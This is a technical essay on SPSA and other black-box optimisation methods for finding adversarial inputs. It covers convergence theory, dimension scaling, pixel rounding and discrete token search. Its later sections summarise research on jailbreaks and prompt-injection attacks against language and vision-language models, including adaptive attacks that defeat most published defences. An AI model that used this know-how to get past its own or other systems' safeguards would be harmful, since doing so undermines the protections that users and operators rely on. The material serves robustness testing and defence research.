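A search with a fixed step size can't settle. Suppose the best setting for a colour value is 0.003 above its current one, and every step moves it by 0.01. The value overshoots by 0.007, steps back to where it began, and keeps alternating. *Error Bounds and Applications for Stochastic Approximation with Non-Decaying Gain* (2020) analyses this kind of search, including SPSA, and bounds the remaining error instead of proving that it vanishes. The remaining error rarely matters to an attacker, who needs a margin below zero, not the exact minimum.

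The fixed measurement distance can matter more. On ImageNet, Uesato and colleagues allowed each colour value to change by at most 2 levels, but a measurement distance of 0.01 is about 2.5 levels. For every colour value, at least one of the two measurements therefore falls outside the limit. If the slope of the loss changes sharply just beyond the limit, the estimate partly reflects changes that the attack isn't allowed to make.

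Adam's steps also fall outside the theorem. Tanaka, Azuma and Sugie give the closest result in *Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation with Norm-Limited Update Vector*. They show that standard SPSA can become unstable and prove that a version that caps the length of each step converges when the perturbations are random signs. For example, an uncapped search for the minimum of x⁴ that starts at x = 10 with a step size of 0.01 jumps to −30 and then to 1,050. Adam also prevents such jumps, but it rescales each variable separately, which changes the step's direction as well as its length.

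Projection is a smaller problem. In *Switch Updating in SPSA Algorithm for Stochastic Optimization with Inequality Constraints*, Jia, Wei and Spall (2023) note that standard SPSA needs modification for constrained problems, and that researchers have proved convergence for versions with projections or penalties. Projection can be slow when the constraints are complicated, but for a per-pixel budget it takes only two lines of code in the sample Spall published in 1998.

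### Functions with kinks

Many neural networks use rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Their slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so condition 2 fails there. The margin loss adds more kinks wherever the highest-scoring wrong class changes.

Kinks alone don't prevent convergence. In *Convergence of Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation for Nondifferentiable Optimization*, He, Fu and Marcus (2003) proved that SPSA reaches the minimum of a continuous convex function even if the function has no derivative at some points. A convex function only curves upwards or stays straight, so it has no separate valleys to trap the search. Where the slope is undefined, the proof uses a subgradient, which is the slope of any line that touches the function at that point without rising above it anywhere. For a rectified linear unit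 at zero, every slope from 0 to 1 is a subgradient, including the two-sided difference, (c − 0)/2c = 0.5.

This theorem also fits the attack because it allows separate upper and lower limits for every variable, as a per-pixel budget does, and accepts random signs. But it still requires the step size and the measurement distance to shrink and, more importantly, it assumes a convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

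Even a linear classifier can fail the convexity requirement. The largest of several straight lines is convex, so subtracting the highest wrong score, as the margin loss does, makes the loss curve downwards. Suppose a single colour value can change by u, anywhere from −8 to 8 levels, and the margin is

1.5 − the larger of 0.3u and −0.1u

The margin is −0.9 at u = 8, where the model is wrong, and 0.7 at u = −8, where it is right. A gradient search that starts at u = −3 moves left, because the margin falls in that direction, and stops at −8 without finding the failure. SPSA does the same unless it measures more than 6 levels away. A second run would succeed if it started to the right of zero.

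### The theorem about global minima

In this example, u = −8 is a local minimum, lower than everything near it but not the lowest point within the budget. *Global Random Optimization by Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation* (Maryak and Chin, 2001) showed that, under suitable conditions, SPSA can escape such points and reach the global minimum.

Earlier researchers had proved that adding carefully chosen random noise to a gradient search can carry it out of local minima. An SPSA gradient estimate already contains random error, so each step is equivalent to a true gradient step plus noise. Maryak and Chin proved that this noise can be enough for the search to converge to a global minimum, in the sense that the probability of being more than any given distance from one falls to zero as the number of steps grows.

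The proof needs 12 conditions. In a later article with the same title, Maryak and Chin (2004) describe these as "quite technical and difficult to check in practice". They also assume for simplicity that the variables have no limits, and they warn that theorems of this type usually describe what happens after many steps. Uesato and colleagues cite the theorem to support their attack but acknowledge that its assumptions don't hold exactly.

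The attack also weakens the mechanism behind the theorem, because averaging many SPSA estimates removes most of the noise that could have carried the search out of a local minimum. On a CIFAR-10 image, the error in a single estimate is typically about 55 times as long as the gradient. Averaging 4,096 estimates reduces the error to 0.87 times the gradient's length, which gives a better downhill direction.

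Maryak and Chin's experiments were encouraging but small. In 2001, all 50 SPSA runs found the global minimum of a two-variable function with thousands of local minima. All ten runs on a ten-variable function also succeeded, with 2,500 measurements each. In 2004, only five of ten runs succeeded on a five-variable version of the same function, and most of the others appeared to be stuck at a local minimum. The later test allowed only 1,000 measurements per run and began with a quarter of the measurement distance. Success therefore probably depended on the settings, even with five variables, and neither article tested a function with close to the 3,072 variables of a CIFAR-10 image.

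### Why Gaussian perturbations break the theory

Random signs satisfy the condition on inverse moments because 1/|Δᵢ| is always 1. Gaussian numbers violate it because they fall near zero often enough to make the average of 1/|Δᵢ| infinite. A standard Gaussian number lies within a small distance t of zero with probability of about 0.8t. In a list of 150,528 Gaussian numbers, the one closest to zero is typically about 0.000008, and dividing by it multiplies the measured difference by about 120,000.

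Averaging more estimates doesn't solve the problem. Take the earlier function f = x₁² + 3·x₂ − x₁·x₃ at the point (1, 0, 2), where the gradient is (0, 3, −1). With Gaussian directions u, dividing gives the following estimate for the first entry:

(3u₂ − u₃) / u₁

The numerator and denominator are independent Gaussian variables with variances 10 and 1. Their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, for which an average of many samples is exactly as spread out as a single sample. The correct value is 0, but half of all single estimates miss it by more than 3.16, and so do half of all averages of a million estimates. With random signs, an average of a million estimates typically misses by 0.003.

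*Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (Guan, Jin and Wang, January 2026) nevertheless describes an attack that divides by Gaussian numbers. The attack finds images that make these models produce harmful text. It keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient estimate and moves every colour value by the same amount, as PGD does. Division by a tiny number does no harm, because entries of −361 and −0.04 both become −1. Dividing by a number also gives the same sign as multiplying by it, so the attack's steps are identical to those of NES with one pair of measurements and a sign step.

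Keeping only the sign also discards the size of the measured difference, which normally sets how far the search moves along each random direction. With random signs, the four possible estimates in the earlier example averaged to exactly (0, 3, −1). If the attack keeps only their signs, the average becomes (0, 1, 0), which contains no information about x₃. The slope of 3 along x₂ always determines which of the two measurements is lower, so the slope of −1 along x₃ affects only the size of the difference.

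Gaussian directions do better here because u₂ is sometimes close enough to zero for x₃ to determine which measurement is lower. The signs average to about (0, 0.80, −0.20). In an image with thousands of colour values, none of which dominates, both kinds of direction give sign steps that average to roughly a multiple of the gradient. Taking the sign therefore makes Gaussian division workable in practice, although Spall's theorem doesn't cover it.

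Spall's theorem also allows perturbations other than random signs. Cao (2014), in *Non-Bernoulli Perturbation Distributions for Small Samples in Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation*, tested a uniform distribution with its middle removed, so that every entry has a magnitude between 0.41 and 1.49. Random signs are the best choice in the long run, but Cao asked whether they are also best for short searches, which matters for an attack that often ends within ten steps.

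In one test with two variables, random signs gave a mean squared error of 0.191 after one step, compared with 0.180 for the alternative. The search began at a squared distance of 0.18 from the minimum, and the alternative used a step size about 11 times smaller, so it led at first mainly because it had barely moved. After 1,000 steps, random signs had the lower error, at 0.042 compared with 0.140.

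### How accuracy falls with dimension

The effect of dimension is easiest to calculate for a loss that is a straight line near the image. With random signs, a single estimate is then

ĝ = (g·Δ)Δ

where g is the true gradient and g·Δ is the sum of its entries after multiplying each by the matching random sign. The average of ĝ is g. The squared length of Δ is D, and (g·Δ)² averages |g|², so the squared length of ĝ averages D·|g|². Subtracting the part that belongs to g leaves an error with an average squared length of (D − 1)·|g|². Averaging n independent estimates divides this by n.

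The average of n estimates therefore has a squared length of about |g|²·(1 + (D − 1)/n), and the cosine of its angle with the true gradient is about

1 / √(1 + (D − 1)/n)

A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. For the three-variable example, the formula gives 0.58 for a single estimate. The four possible estimates have cosines of 0.37, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.37, and their root mean square is also 0.58.

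| Image | Pairs of measurements (n) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, D = 3,072 | 1 | 0.018 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8,192 | 0.85 |
| 224 by 224 photograph, D = 150,528 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 224 by 224 photograph | 256 | 0.04 |
| 224 by 224 photograph | 4,096 | 0.16 |
| 224 by 224 photograph | 8,192 | 0.23 |

If Uesato and colleagues' batch size of 8,192 refers to queries, as the CleverHans code suggests, the rows with 4,096 pairs describe their attack. When the loss is linear, the cosine equals the share of the best possible improvement that a step of a given length achieves. With 4,096 pairs, that share is 76% on a CIFAR-10 image but only 16% on the larger photograph.

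For the photograph, SPSA takes about 50,000 pairs of measurements to reach a cosine of 0.5 between the estimated and true gradients, and about 640,000 to reach 0.9. Measuring one variable at a time takes 150,528 pairs and recovers the gradient exactly if the loss is linear and noiseless. SPSA therefore saves queries only when a rough direction is good enough, and it takes more queries when the tester wants an accurate gradient.

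A curved loss adds a bias that can also grow with dimension. The formulas of Li and colleagues imply that the average error in entry i is about

(c²/6) × (fᵢᵢᵢ + 3 × the sum of fⱼⱼᵢ over every other variable j)

where the subscripts show which variables the third derivative refers to. Measuring one variable at a time leaves only the first term. For the function x₁·x₂², for example, that method gives the slope along x₁ exactly, while SPSA's estimate is too high by c² on average. With 150,528 variables, the sum has 150,527 terms. If most of them have the same sign, even a small c can leave a noticeable bias.

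### Why Spall found a D-fold saving

These calculations are consistent with Spall's result that SPSA needs only 1/D as many measurements as a method that measures one variable at a time. That result does not compare SPSA with using the true gradient, and it holds in the limit as the number of measurements grows.

In that limit, the search is near the minimum and the gradient is close to zero. The interference between variables is proportional to the gradient, so it also shrinks, and measurement noise becomes the main source of error. If each measurement has noise with variance σ², the estimate of a single gradient entry has a noise variance of σ²/(2c²) under both SPSA and finite differences. SPSA therefore reaches the same accuracy per step with two measurements as finite differences do with 2D.

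An attack on an image classifier usually lacks both features. A classifier with fixed behaviour gives the same scores for the same image every time, so the measurements have no noise. Spall notes that SPSA is most effective, relative to other methods, when the measurements are noisy. The search also tends to end with most colour values at the edge of the budget, where the loss would fall further if they could keep moving. The gradient there isn't zero, so the interference doesn't fade.

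SPSA converges more slowly than methods that use true gradients, even in theory. According to Spall, the distance to the minimum after k steps generally shrinks at best as k^−1/2 with gradient measurements and as k^−1/3 with estimates from function values. At these rates, reducing the distance to a tenth takes 100 times as many steps with gradient measurements and 1,000 times as many with estimates. Spall cautions that such rates may not describe short searches.

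### Worst-case bounds and effective dimension

*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) gives bounds for methods that, like SPSA, compare pairs of function values at random perturbations. The bounds apply after any number of steps, not only in the limit. For convex functions in D dimensions, such methods lose at most a factor of √D in convergence rate compared with ordinary stochastic gradient methods. If the error with gradients shrinks as 1/√k over k steps, the error with paired measurements shrinks as √(D/k), so reaching the same error takes about D times as many steps, or about 150,000 times as many for a 224 by 224 photograph.

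Duchi and colleagues also proved that no method restricted to such measurements can do much better on every convex problem. Their bounds match up to constant factors, and in some cases logarithmic ones. Nesterov and Spokoiny similarly showed in 2017 that gradient-free methods need at most about D times as many steps as gradient methods. In the same year, Shamir published a simpler method that is also optimal for convex functions with kinks. These are worst-case results for convex functions, so they don't predict how many queries an attack on a particular network will need.

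Many problems are easier for SPSA than the worst case because the loss is nearly straight in most directions. Random errors in an SPSA step harm the search along directions in which the loss curves upwards, but errors along nearly straight directions cancel over time and do little harm. The number of steps SPSA needs compared with a gradient search therefore depends on the effective dimension, which is the total curvature summed over all directions divided by the largest curvature in any one direction. If a photograph's loss curved equally in 100 directions and not at all in the rest, SPSA would need roughly 100 times as many steps as a gradient search, instead of 150,528 times as many.

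Malladi and colleagues used this argument in 2023 to explain the success of MeZO, a version of SPSA that fine-tunes language models with billions of weights. MeZO worked, although a slowdown by a factor of billions would have made it useless. But MeZO adjusts the weights of a model that training has already brought close to a good solution, whereas an attack adjusts pixels. Low curvature also allows a search to take larger steps, but this helps an attack less because a perturbation budget limits how far those steps can go.

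An attack with a per-pixel budget depends more on how evenly the gradient is spread over the image. Suppose the loss is linear and only 5,000 of the photograph's 150,528 colour values affect it, all equally. After 4,096 pairs of measurements, SPSA has the right sign for about 82% of those 5,000 values and achieves 63% of the largest possible change in the loss. If all 150,528 values mattered equally, it would achieve 13%. The cosine is 0.16 in both cases because it also counts errors in values that don't affect the loss, so the formula can make an attack look less effective than it is.

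### When one failure is enough

Defenders of SPSA can reply that an attack doesn't need to converge, because it succeeds if it finds just one image within the budget that the model gets wrong, even if the gradient estimates were poor.

Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model makes it possible to test this reply. In the earlier example, an attacker who knew the signs of all 150,528 weights could shift the sum by about 15. Suppose SPSA pools all its estimates and then moves each value to the edge of the budget that the average favours:

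| Queries | Signs that are right | Shift in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.1% | 0.03 |
| 256 | 51.2% | 0.35 |
| 8,192 | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| 81,920 | 69.9% | 6.0 |
| 819,200 | 95.0% | 13.6 |

If the model's margin is 1.5, as in the panda example, SPSA needs about 4,700 queries to reduce it to zero. By then, it has the right sign for only 55% of the values. Measuring one value at a time with the same number of queries would cover 2,350 values and shift the sum by 0.24. The reply is therefore correct for a model with a small margin, where using a poor estimate of the whole gradient shifts the sum further than using exact knowledge of a small part of it.

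SPSA loses this advantage at about 160,000 queries, after which measuring one input value at a time shifts the sum further. This crossover applies only to a linear model, whose gradient is constant. On a real network, the gradient changes as the attack alters the image, so earlier measurements become outdated. On ImageNet, ZOO still performed worse than SPSA after far more than 160,000 queries.

The reply is much weaker when the attack finds nothing. Overcoming a margin of 12 takes about 490,000 queries, roughly 100 times as many as a margin of 1.5, and a margin of 14 takes about 990,000. At a margin of 14, an adversarial example still exists within the perturbation budget, because the largest possible shift is 15, but an attack that stopped at 819,200 queries would miss it, and the image would wrongly count as robust.

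## Discrete inputs such as rounded pixels and text

SPSA measures the loss after moving every input value by a small amount, but many inputs can take only certain values. Image files store whole numbers, and text consists of words or parts of words. With images, a tester can handle this by carefully choosing how far to move the values. Text is much harder because its units have no natural order for a search to follow.

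### Measurement distances and colour levels

On a scale from 0 to 1, the 256 levels of an ordinary image are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. A tester who runs the network directly can enter values between two levels. A tester who has to upload an image file can't, because saving the file rounds every value to the nearest level. The table shows what happens to a colour value at level 100 when SPSA moves it up and down by the measurement distance δ:

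| δ | Distance in levels | Moved up, then rounded | Moved down, then rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.03 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.0039 | 1 | 101 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 103 | 97 |

With the two smallest distances, rounding turns both queries back into the original image. Their losses are then equal, so SPSA estimates a gradient of zero however steep the loss is. A distance of 0.01 still changes the image, although rounding increases it from 2.55 levels to 3. SPSA divides by the planned distance, so every entry of the estimate is about 18% too large, but Adam cancels a factor shared by all entries.

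Small distances work slightly better once the search has begun, because the attack usually keeps fractional values between steps. A value of 100.49 rounds to 100, but raising it by 0.03 levels makes it round to 101. If the values are spread evenly between levels, a distance of 0.0001 changes about 5% of them, each by a full level. The estimate then contains information only about those values, and its entries for the others are noise.

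Gaussian directions have a small advantage here. Ilyas and colleagues used a spread of 0.001 for NES, about a quarter of a level. If the tester added random-sign changes of that size to an original image and saved it, rounding would erase them all. About 5% of Gaussian changes, however, are large enough to push a value past the halfway point to the next level, so NES would still pick up a faint signal.

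If a pixel starts at a whole level, the distance must exceed half a level, or about 0.002, to reliably change its rounded value. One full level is convenient because rounding leaves it unchanged. But in two-sided SPSA, the error from the loss's curvature grows with the square of the distance, so increasing the distance from 0.0001 to one level multiplies that error by about 1,500.

In Hayes's experiments, that error was too small to matter for two-sided SPSA, which did best at 0.01, the largest distance tested. The one-sided version did best at 0.0001, which presumably depended on sending unrounded numbers to the network. The two-sided version is therefore the better choice for a tester who has to upload image files.

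Copying a distance from a published attack can also go wrong, because networks use different scales. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) give two conversions for Inception v3, one mapping the levels to a range from −0.5 to 0.5 and the other to a range from −1 to 1. On the second scale, a distance of 0.01 is only 1.3 levels. An outsider usually doesn't know which conversion a model uses, so setting the distance in levels is safer. Bu and colleagues add that some attacks described as black-box, including ZOO, call the target's own conversion step, which a real outsider couldn't do.

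### Rounding the finished image

Rounding can also undo a successful attack. In Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, with 150,528 values and weights of size 0.01, moving every value by 0.4 levels in the direction that helps the attack shifts the sum by about 2.4. That is enough to overcome the panda's margin of 1.5. But saving the image rounds every value back to its original level, so the model classifies the image correctly again.

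Bu and colleagues ran 20 published tools with their default settings and rounded the images that the tools produced. Fourteen tools lost some of their successes, and eight lost more than half. These are four of the results on ImageNet pictures:

| Attack | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 100% | 100% |
| NES with PGD steps | 100% | 53% |
| Bandit attack | 94% | 11% |
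| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 100% | 10% |

BIM lost nothing because it changes values by whole levels. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that works, so rounding can easily undo it. They had already described this problem in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, noting that rounding rarely matters for changes of about 10% of the colour range but can't be ignored for much smaller ones. They repaired the rounded image by changing one pixel value at a time, and reported success rates only for valid images. Bu and colleagues' 10% figure therefore applies to the tool as they ran it, not to Carlini and Wagner's published results.

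Bu and colleagues did not test SPSA, and they warn against comparing the tools with one another because the settings differed. NES is the most similar method in their study, and rounding undid almost half its successes. Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA until a wrong class led by 5, which gives some protection because it leaves room for a small loss from rounding. Stopping at the first misclassification leaves no such room. A tester can easily solve this by rounding the image before checking the margin, so that only a valid image can count as a failure.

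Rounding can also push a change over the budget. Several of the studies described earlier allowed changes of up to 0.05, which is 12.75 levels. If a pixel value starts at a whole level and moves by the full amount, rounding can make the change 13 levels, slightly over the budget. Rounding towards the original image avoids this.

Bu and colleagues also built an attack that searches only among whole-number pixel levels. It uses the results of earlier queries to separate promising images from unpromising ones and gradually narrows the search to the better regions. They report success rates close to 100%, including 100% against the guided denoiser. Their attack doesn't estimate a gradient, but SPSA also has a version for whole numbers.

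### Discrete SPSA

The first discrete versions of SPSA were for allocating resources that come in whole units, such as search teams or network capacity. In *Discrete Optimization via SPSA*, Gerencsér, Hill and Vágó (2001) rounded each step to whole numbers so that the search stayed on the integer grid. In *Stochastic Approximation on Discrete Sets Using Simultaneous Difference Approximations*, Hill, Gerencsér and Vágó (2004) proved that a version with shrinking steps converges for functions that are a sum of convex functions, one for each variable.

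Wang and Spall introduced the version now called DSPSA in 2011. They remark that the earlier algorithm can fail to reach the minimum even in simple examples. Wang (2013), in *Optimization with Discrete Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation Using Noisy Loss Function Measurements*, adds that the earlier algorithm stops at the point next to the minimum on some single-variable problems.

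DSPSA lets the search point take fractional values but measures the function only at whole-number points. Each step works as follows:

1. Round every entry of the search point θ down to a whole number and add ½. This gives the midpoint m of the grid cell that contains θ.
2. Draw a vector Δ of random signs.
3. Measure the function at m + Δ/2 and m − Δ/2, which are opposite corners of the cell.
4. Subtract the second measurement from the first and divide by Δᵢ to get entry i of the estimate.
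5. Move θ against the estimate, using a step size that shrinks over time.

After the last step, the tester rounds θ to the nearest whole numbers. Step 4 does not divide by a distance because the two corners are 1 apart in every variable.

Take the function t₁² + t₂², whose minimum is at (0, 0), and a search that has reached (1.3, −0.6). Rounding down gives (1, −1), so the midpoint is (1.5, −0.5). Suppose the random signs are (+, −). The two corners are (2, −1) and (1, 0), and the measurements are

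4 + 1 = 5 and 1 + 0 = 1

The difference is 4, and dividing by the signs gives the estimate (4, −4). With a step size of 0.1, the search moves to (0.9, −0.2), which is closer to the minimum.

The other possible pair of corners, (2, 0) and (1, −1), gives measurements of 4 and 2 and an estimate of (2, 2). The two estimates average to (3, −1), exactly the gradient of t₁² + t₂² at the midpoint, so the interference cancels as in ordinary SPSA.

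For an image, the grid would be the colour levels. Every query would then be a valid image, and the two images in each pair would differ by one level in every colour value.

### When DSPSA converges

Wang and Spall proved that DSPSA reaches the minimum with probability 1 under conditions that mostly resemble Spall's for continuous functions. The main addition replaces the usual requirement of smoothness, which has no meaning on a grid. It is

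ḡ(m) · (θ − θ*) > 0

where θ* is the minimum and ḡ(m) is the average of the estimates over all possible signs. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The inequality has to hold at every point θ other than the minimum, and for every cell that touches θ. In other words, the average step must always point less than 90 degrees away from the direction of the minimum.

The example satisfies the condition at (1.3, −0.6), where the product is 3 × 1.3 + (−1) × (−0.6) = 4.5. Wang and Spall showed that two classes of function satisfy it everywhere:

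- sums of strictly convex functions of one variable each, such as t₁² + t₂², with the minimum at a grid point
- convex functions that are linear within each cell and have a single minimum

Wang added certain quadratic functions in which the squared terms outweigh the products of different variables, such as 2t₁² + 2t₁t₂ + 2t₂². The function t₁² + 4t₁t₂ + 5t₂² doesn't qualify, although it also curves upwards in every direction and has its only minimum at (0, 0). At (1, −1), the average estimate from one of the neighbouring cells is (1, 1), which is at right angles to the direction of the minimum.

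The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as one of Wang and Spall's experiments shows. They tested DSPSA on two functions of 200 variables, starting with every variable at 10 and allowing about 10,000 measurements. The first function was the sum of the squared variables, which satisfies the condition. The second combined squares, cubes and fourth powers of sums of many variables, and doesn't satisfy it. DSPSA still worked on the second function, and it beat a simple random search on both, with and without noise in the measurements.

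The random search was a weak competitor, though. It could change only one variable by 1 at a time, so it needed at least 2,000 successful moves to get from the starting point to the minimum, while DSPSA can move all 200 variables at once. The experiment shows that DSPSA can handle a few hundred variables, but it provides little evidence of how DSPSA compares with stronger discrete methods.

Neither publication applied DSPSA to an image classifier. Wang's main application was choosing vaccination and school-closure policies in a simulated influenza epidemic. A classifier's loss generally isn't convex, so a DSPSA attack would be no more guaranteed to find a failure than one using ordinary SPSA. But the colour levels have a meaningful order. Level 101 is between 100 and 102 in brightness as well as in number, so measuring the loss at two neighbouring levels usually helps predict the loss at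 the next one.

### Why token numbers mislead the search

Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give each token a whole number. DSPSA is poorly suited to searching over these numbers because they are only labels. Token 501, for example, needn't be closer in meaning to token 500 than to token 20,000.

Suppose a tester has to choose one token from a vocabulary of three. The losses are 3 for token 1, 5 for token 2 and 1 for token 3, so token 3 is the best choice. A DSPSA search starts at 1.4, between tokens 1 and 2. It measures losses of 3 and 5, estimates a slope of +2 and moves down. Wang describes a version for limited ranges that keeps the measurements within the allowed numbers. With this version, the search ends at token 1, with a loss of 3.

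Renumbering the same tokens can put their losses in the order 5, 3 and 1 without changing the model. From the same starting point, the search now measures 5 and 3, estimates a slope of −2 and moves up. The slope between tokens 2 and 3 is also −2, so the search continues to token 3 and reaches the loss of 1.

| Order of the losses | Slope at 1.4 | Slope × (1.4 − 3) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 1 | +2 | −3.2 | stops at loss 3 |
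| 5, 3, 1 | −2 | +3.2 | reaches loss 1 |

The third column shows the convergence condition, which fails for the first numbering and holds for the second. A tester could always satisfy it for a single token by numbering the vocabulary in order of loss, but that requires measuring the loss of every token, which leaves nothing to search for. With several tokens, the best order for one position also depends on the tokens in the other positions. Wang notes more generally that options that don't form a grid have to be mapped to whole numbers before DSPSA can use them, and that there are many possible mappings.

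Changing all the variables at once causes a second problem for text. In an image, SPSA makes thousands of tiny changes for each pair of measurements, and their effects roughly add up. In a sentence, it would replace every word with an unrelated one, so the difference between the two measurements would contain almost no information about the effect of changing any single word.

Text also lacks a natural perturbation budget. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of inserting "not", which changes one token but can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If a model that judges film reviews then changes its answer, its new answer may be correct. For images, limiting the change to each pixel is usually enough to keep the correct answer the same.

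### Searching embeddings

A language model first replaces each token with its embedding, a long list of numbers learned in training. These numbers can vary continuously, and tokens with related meanings often have similar embeddings. SPSA could therefore search over a text's embeddings as it would over an image's pixels.

To do this, the tester needs to insert numbers into the model after the point where it reads the text, which a text-only service doesn't allow. A tester with this access usually has the weights too, and can calculate the exact gradient with far less computation. SPSA would then be useful mainly as a check for gradient masking, as it is for image classifiers with open weights.

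The search result also has to be converted back to text. Suppose, for simplicity, that an embedding is a single number, with one token at 0 and another at 1, and that their losses are 2.0 and 1.5. If the search finds a loss of 0.2 at the point 0.4, the nearest token is the one at 0, whose loss is 2.0, so the tester ends up with the worse of the two tokens. Rounding pixels causes the same problem on a smaller scale. It moves a colour value by at most half a level, which is too little to see, whereas the nearest token can be far from the point that the search found.

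### Searching a distribution over tokens

Guo and colleagues instead searched for a set of probabilities. For each position in the text, their method stores a probability for every token in the vocabulary and tries to lower the average loss of texts drawn with those probabilities. In the three-token example, the average loss is

3p₁ + 5p₂ + 1p₃

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of the three tokens. If all three start at one third, the average is 3. Moving 0.1 of the probability from token 2 to token 3 lowers it by 0.4, and continuing in the same way leads to token 3. Renumbering the tokens only changes the order in which the terms appear, so the search no longer depends on the labels.

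Representing text with probabilities instead of token numbers greatly increases the number of variables. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a 20-token passage requires a million probabilities instead of 20 token numbers.

Guo and colleagues used the model's gradients to make the search manageable. They fed the model a mixture of embeddings, weighted by the probabilities, and adjusted the probabilities by gradient descent. They added terms to the loss that favoured fluent text and kept the meaning close to the original. Since a mixture of embeddings isn't a real text, they then drew actual tokens repeatedly until the model misclassified the result or they reached a limit. Against BERT, an early language model, this reduced accuracy on a news-sorting task to 2.5%. They report 10.6% for what was arguably the best earlier attack, which replaced words using only queries.

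A tester without the weights could in principle apply SPSA to the probabilities, since it tolerates noisy measurements, but the noise would be severe. In the example, moving 0.01 of the probability from token 2 to token 3 changes the average loss by 0.04. The loss of a single draw is 1, 3 or 5, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. The tester would need to average about 1,700 draws to reduce the error to the size of the change, even in this example with one position and three tokens.

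Once Guo and colleagues had found good probabilities on one model, they could also sample texts from them and try those texts on a different model. This transfer attack requires only the target model's final answers.

### Searching the text directly

The remaining approach is to propose real texts and keep those that work better. The simplest version replaces a token at random and keeps the replacement if the loss falls, much as Square Attack does with squares of pixels. In the three-token example, this search can go from token 1 to token 3 without passing through token 2. More elaborate versions combine parts of earlier attempts or ask another language model to write the next attempt based on earlier results.

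Researchers use both gradients and direct search. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) covers prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material a model will read, such as a web page or an email. Of its 37 attack papers, 14 describe automated optimisation. Six use gradients, which require the model's weights, and eight use evolutionary methods or random sampling guided by the model's responses.

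### How well gradient-style search works on text

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive recent test of such attacks. It examined 12 defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to produce content it is supposed to refuse). Most of the defences' developers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

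Nasr and colleagues describe current gradient-based attacks on text as "still unreliable" and generally recommend working with the text directly, because the set of possible texts is vast and a small change in wording can have a large, unpredictable effect on the model's behaviour. This sensitivity also undermines SPSA, since an estimated slope is useful only if it still holds a short distance away. Gradient-based search on text also takes many queries. Nasr and colleagues cite a well-known method that uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise 20 tokens.

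However, the experiments by Nasr and colleagues provide little evidence that gradient-based attacks are unreliable. They ran such an attack against only one of the 12 defences, and it succeeded 96% of the time. An attack based on reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns from the scores of its earlier attempts, succeeded 98% of the time against the same defence. A two-point gap doesn't show that one method is unreliable and the other isn't. They base their verdict more on earlier attacks, which they describe as slow, costly and hard to tune.

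The comparison with human testers is clearer. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while for every case at least one participant succeeded. Individual attempts usually failed, and against one defence, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded on any of the six models tested. The result shows that a large group of motivated people can find failures that one algorithm misses, but not that a typical person is a better tester than the algorithm.

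Nasr and colleagues found that the probability the model gave to the desired output was not a useful score for the automated search in that comparison. They relied instead on written feedback and a 1-to-10 rating from another language model. SPSA can't use written feedback, and a whole-number rating would often be the same for both measurements in a pair. Probabilities can still guide an attack, since the reinforcement-learning attack used scores based on them against several other defences.

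*Claudini* (2026) reports better results for gradient-based attacks when testers have full access to the weights. AI agents designed new gradient-guided attacks, and the best one succeeded in 100% of tests against a model trained to resist prompt injections, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after tuning. The strongest attack by one of the agents, Claude Opus 4.6, searches over a continuous stand-in for the tokens, as Guo and colleagues' method does. In these tests, the attacks only had to make the model output one fixed word, so the result may not carry over to more complicated failures. Still, it shows that gradient-based search on text was less limited than its results in 2025 suggested.

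Neither study tested SPSA. Gradient-guided attacks rely on exact gradients from inside the model, so their success doesn't support using SPSA on text. A tester who has those gradients doesn't need an estimate. Without the weights, a tester can use direct search, which avoids both the problem of token order and the need to turn numbers back into words.

SPSA is easier to apply to a language model that also accepts images. The tester can keep the text fixed and search over the pixels, as Guan and colleagues did in their attack on vision-language models. Colour levels are ordered and have a natural limit on how much they can be changed, and rounding during upload does not erase a measurement distance of at least one level. The tester can still compute the loss from the model's text output if they can get a numerical score for it.

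## Whether SPSA is a fair test of a deployed model

A test of a deployed model can be fair in two senses. It can be realistic, meaning that an outsider with only public access could run the same search. It can also be even-handed, meaning that it doesn't make a model look stronger or weaker for reasons unrelated to robustness.

SPSA results can be right about a deployed service but wrong about the model behind it. Suppose two companies deploy identical classifiers, but one service returns a score for every class and the other returns only the winning label. SPSA breaks the first but fails on the second because it has no scores to measure. These results correctly predict what an outsider with SPSA could do to each service, but they are wrong as a comparison of the two models, which have exactly the same adversarial examples.

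The case for using SPSA on a deployed model has four premises:

1. The service returns something from which the tester can calculate a loss.
2. Repeated queries reach the same system, so a difference between two measurements comes from the image.
3. The tester can afford the queries.
4. A lower loss brings the model closer to the failure that the tester cares about.

Most of the experiments described so far satisfied all four, because the researchers ran the classifiers themselves. Commercial services often don't.

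### A loss from incomplete scores

Ilyas and colleagues ran into the first problem in 2018, when they attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels photographs. For each image, the service returned a list of labels with confidence scores, but the scores were not probabilities, the list varied in length, and Google did not publish the full set of possible labels.

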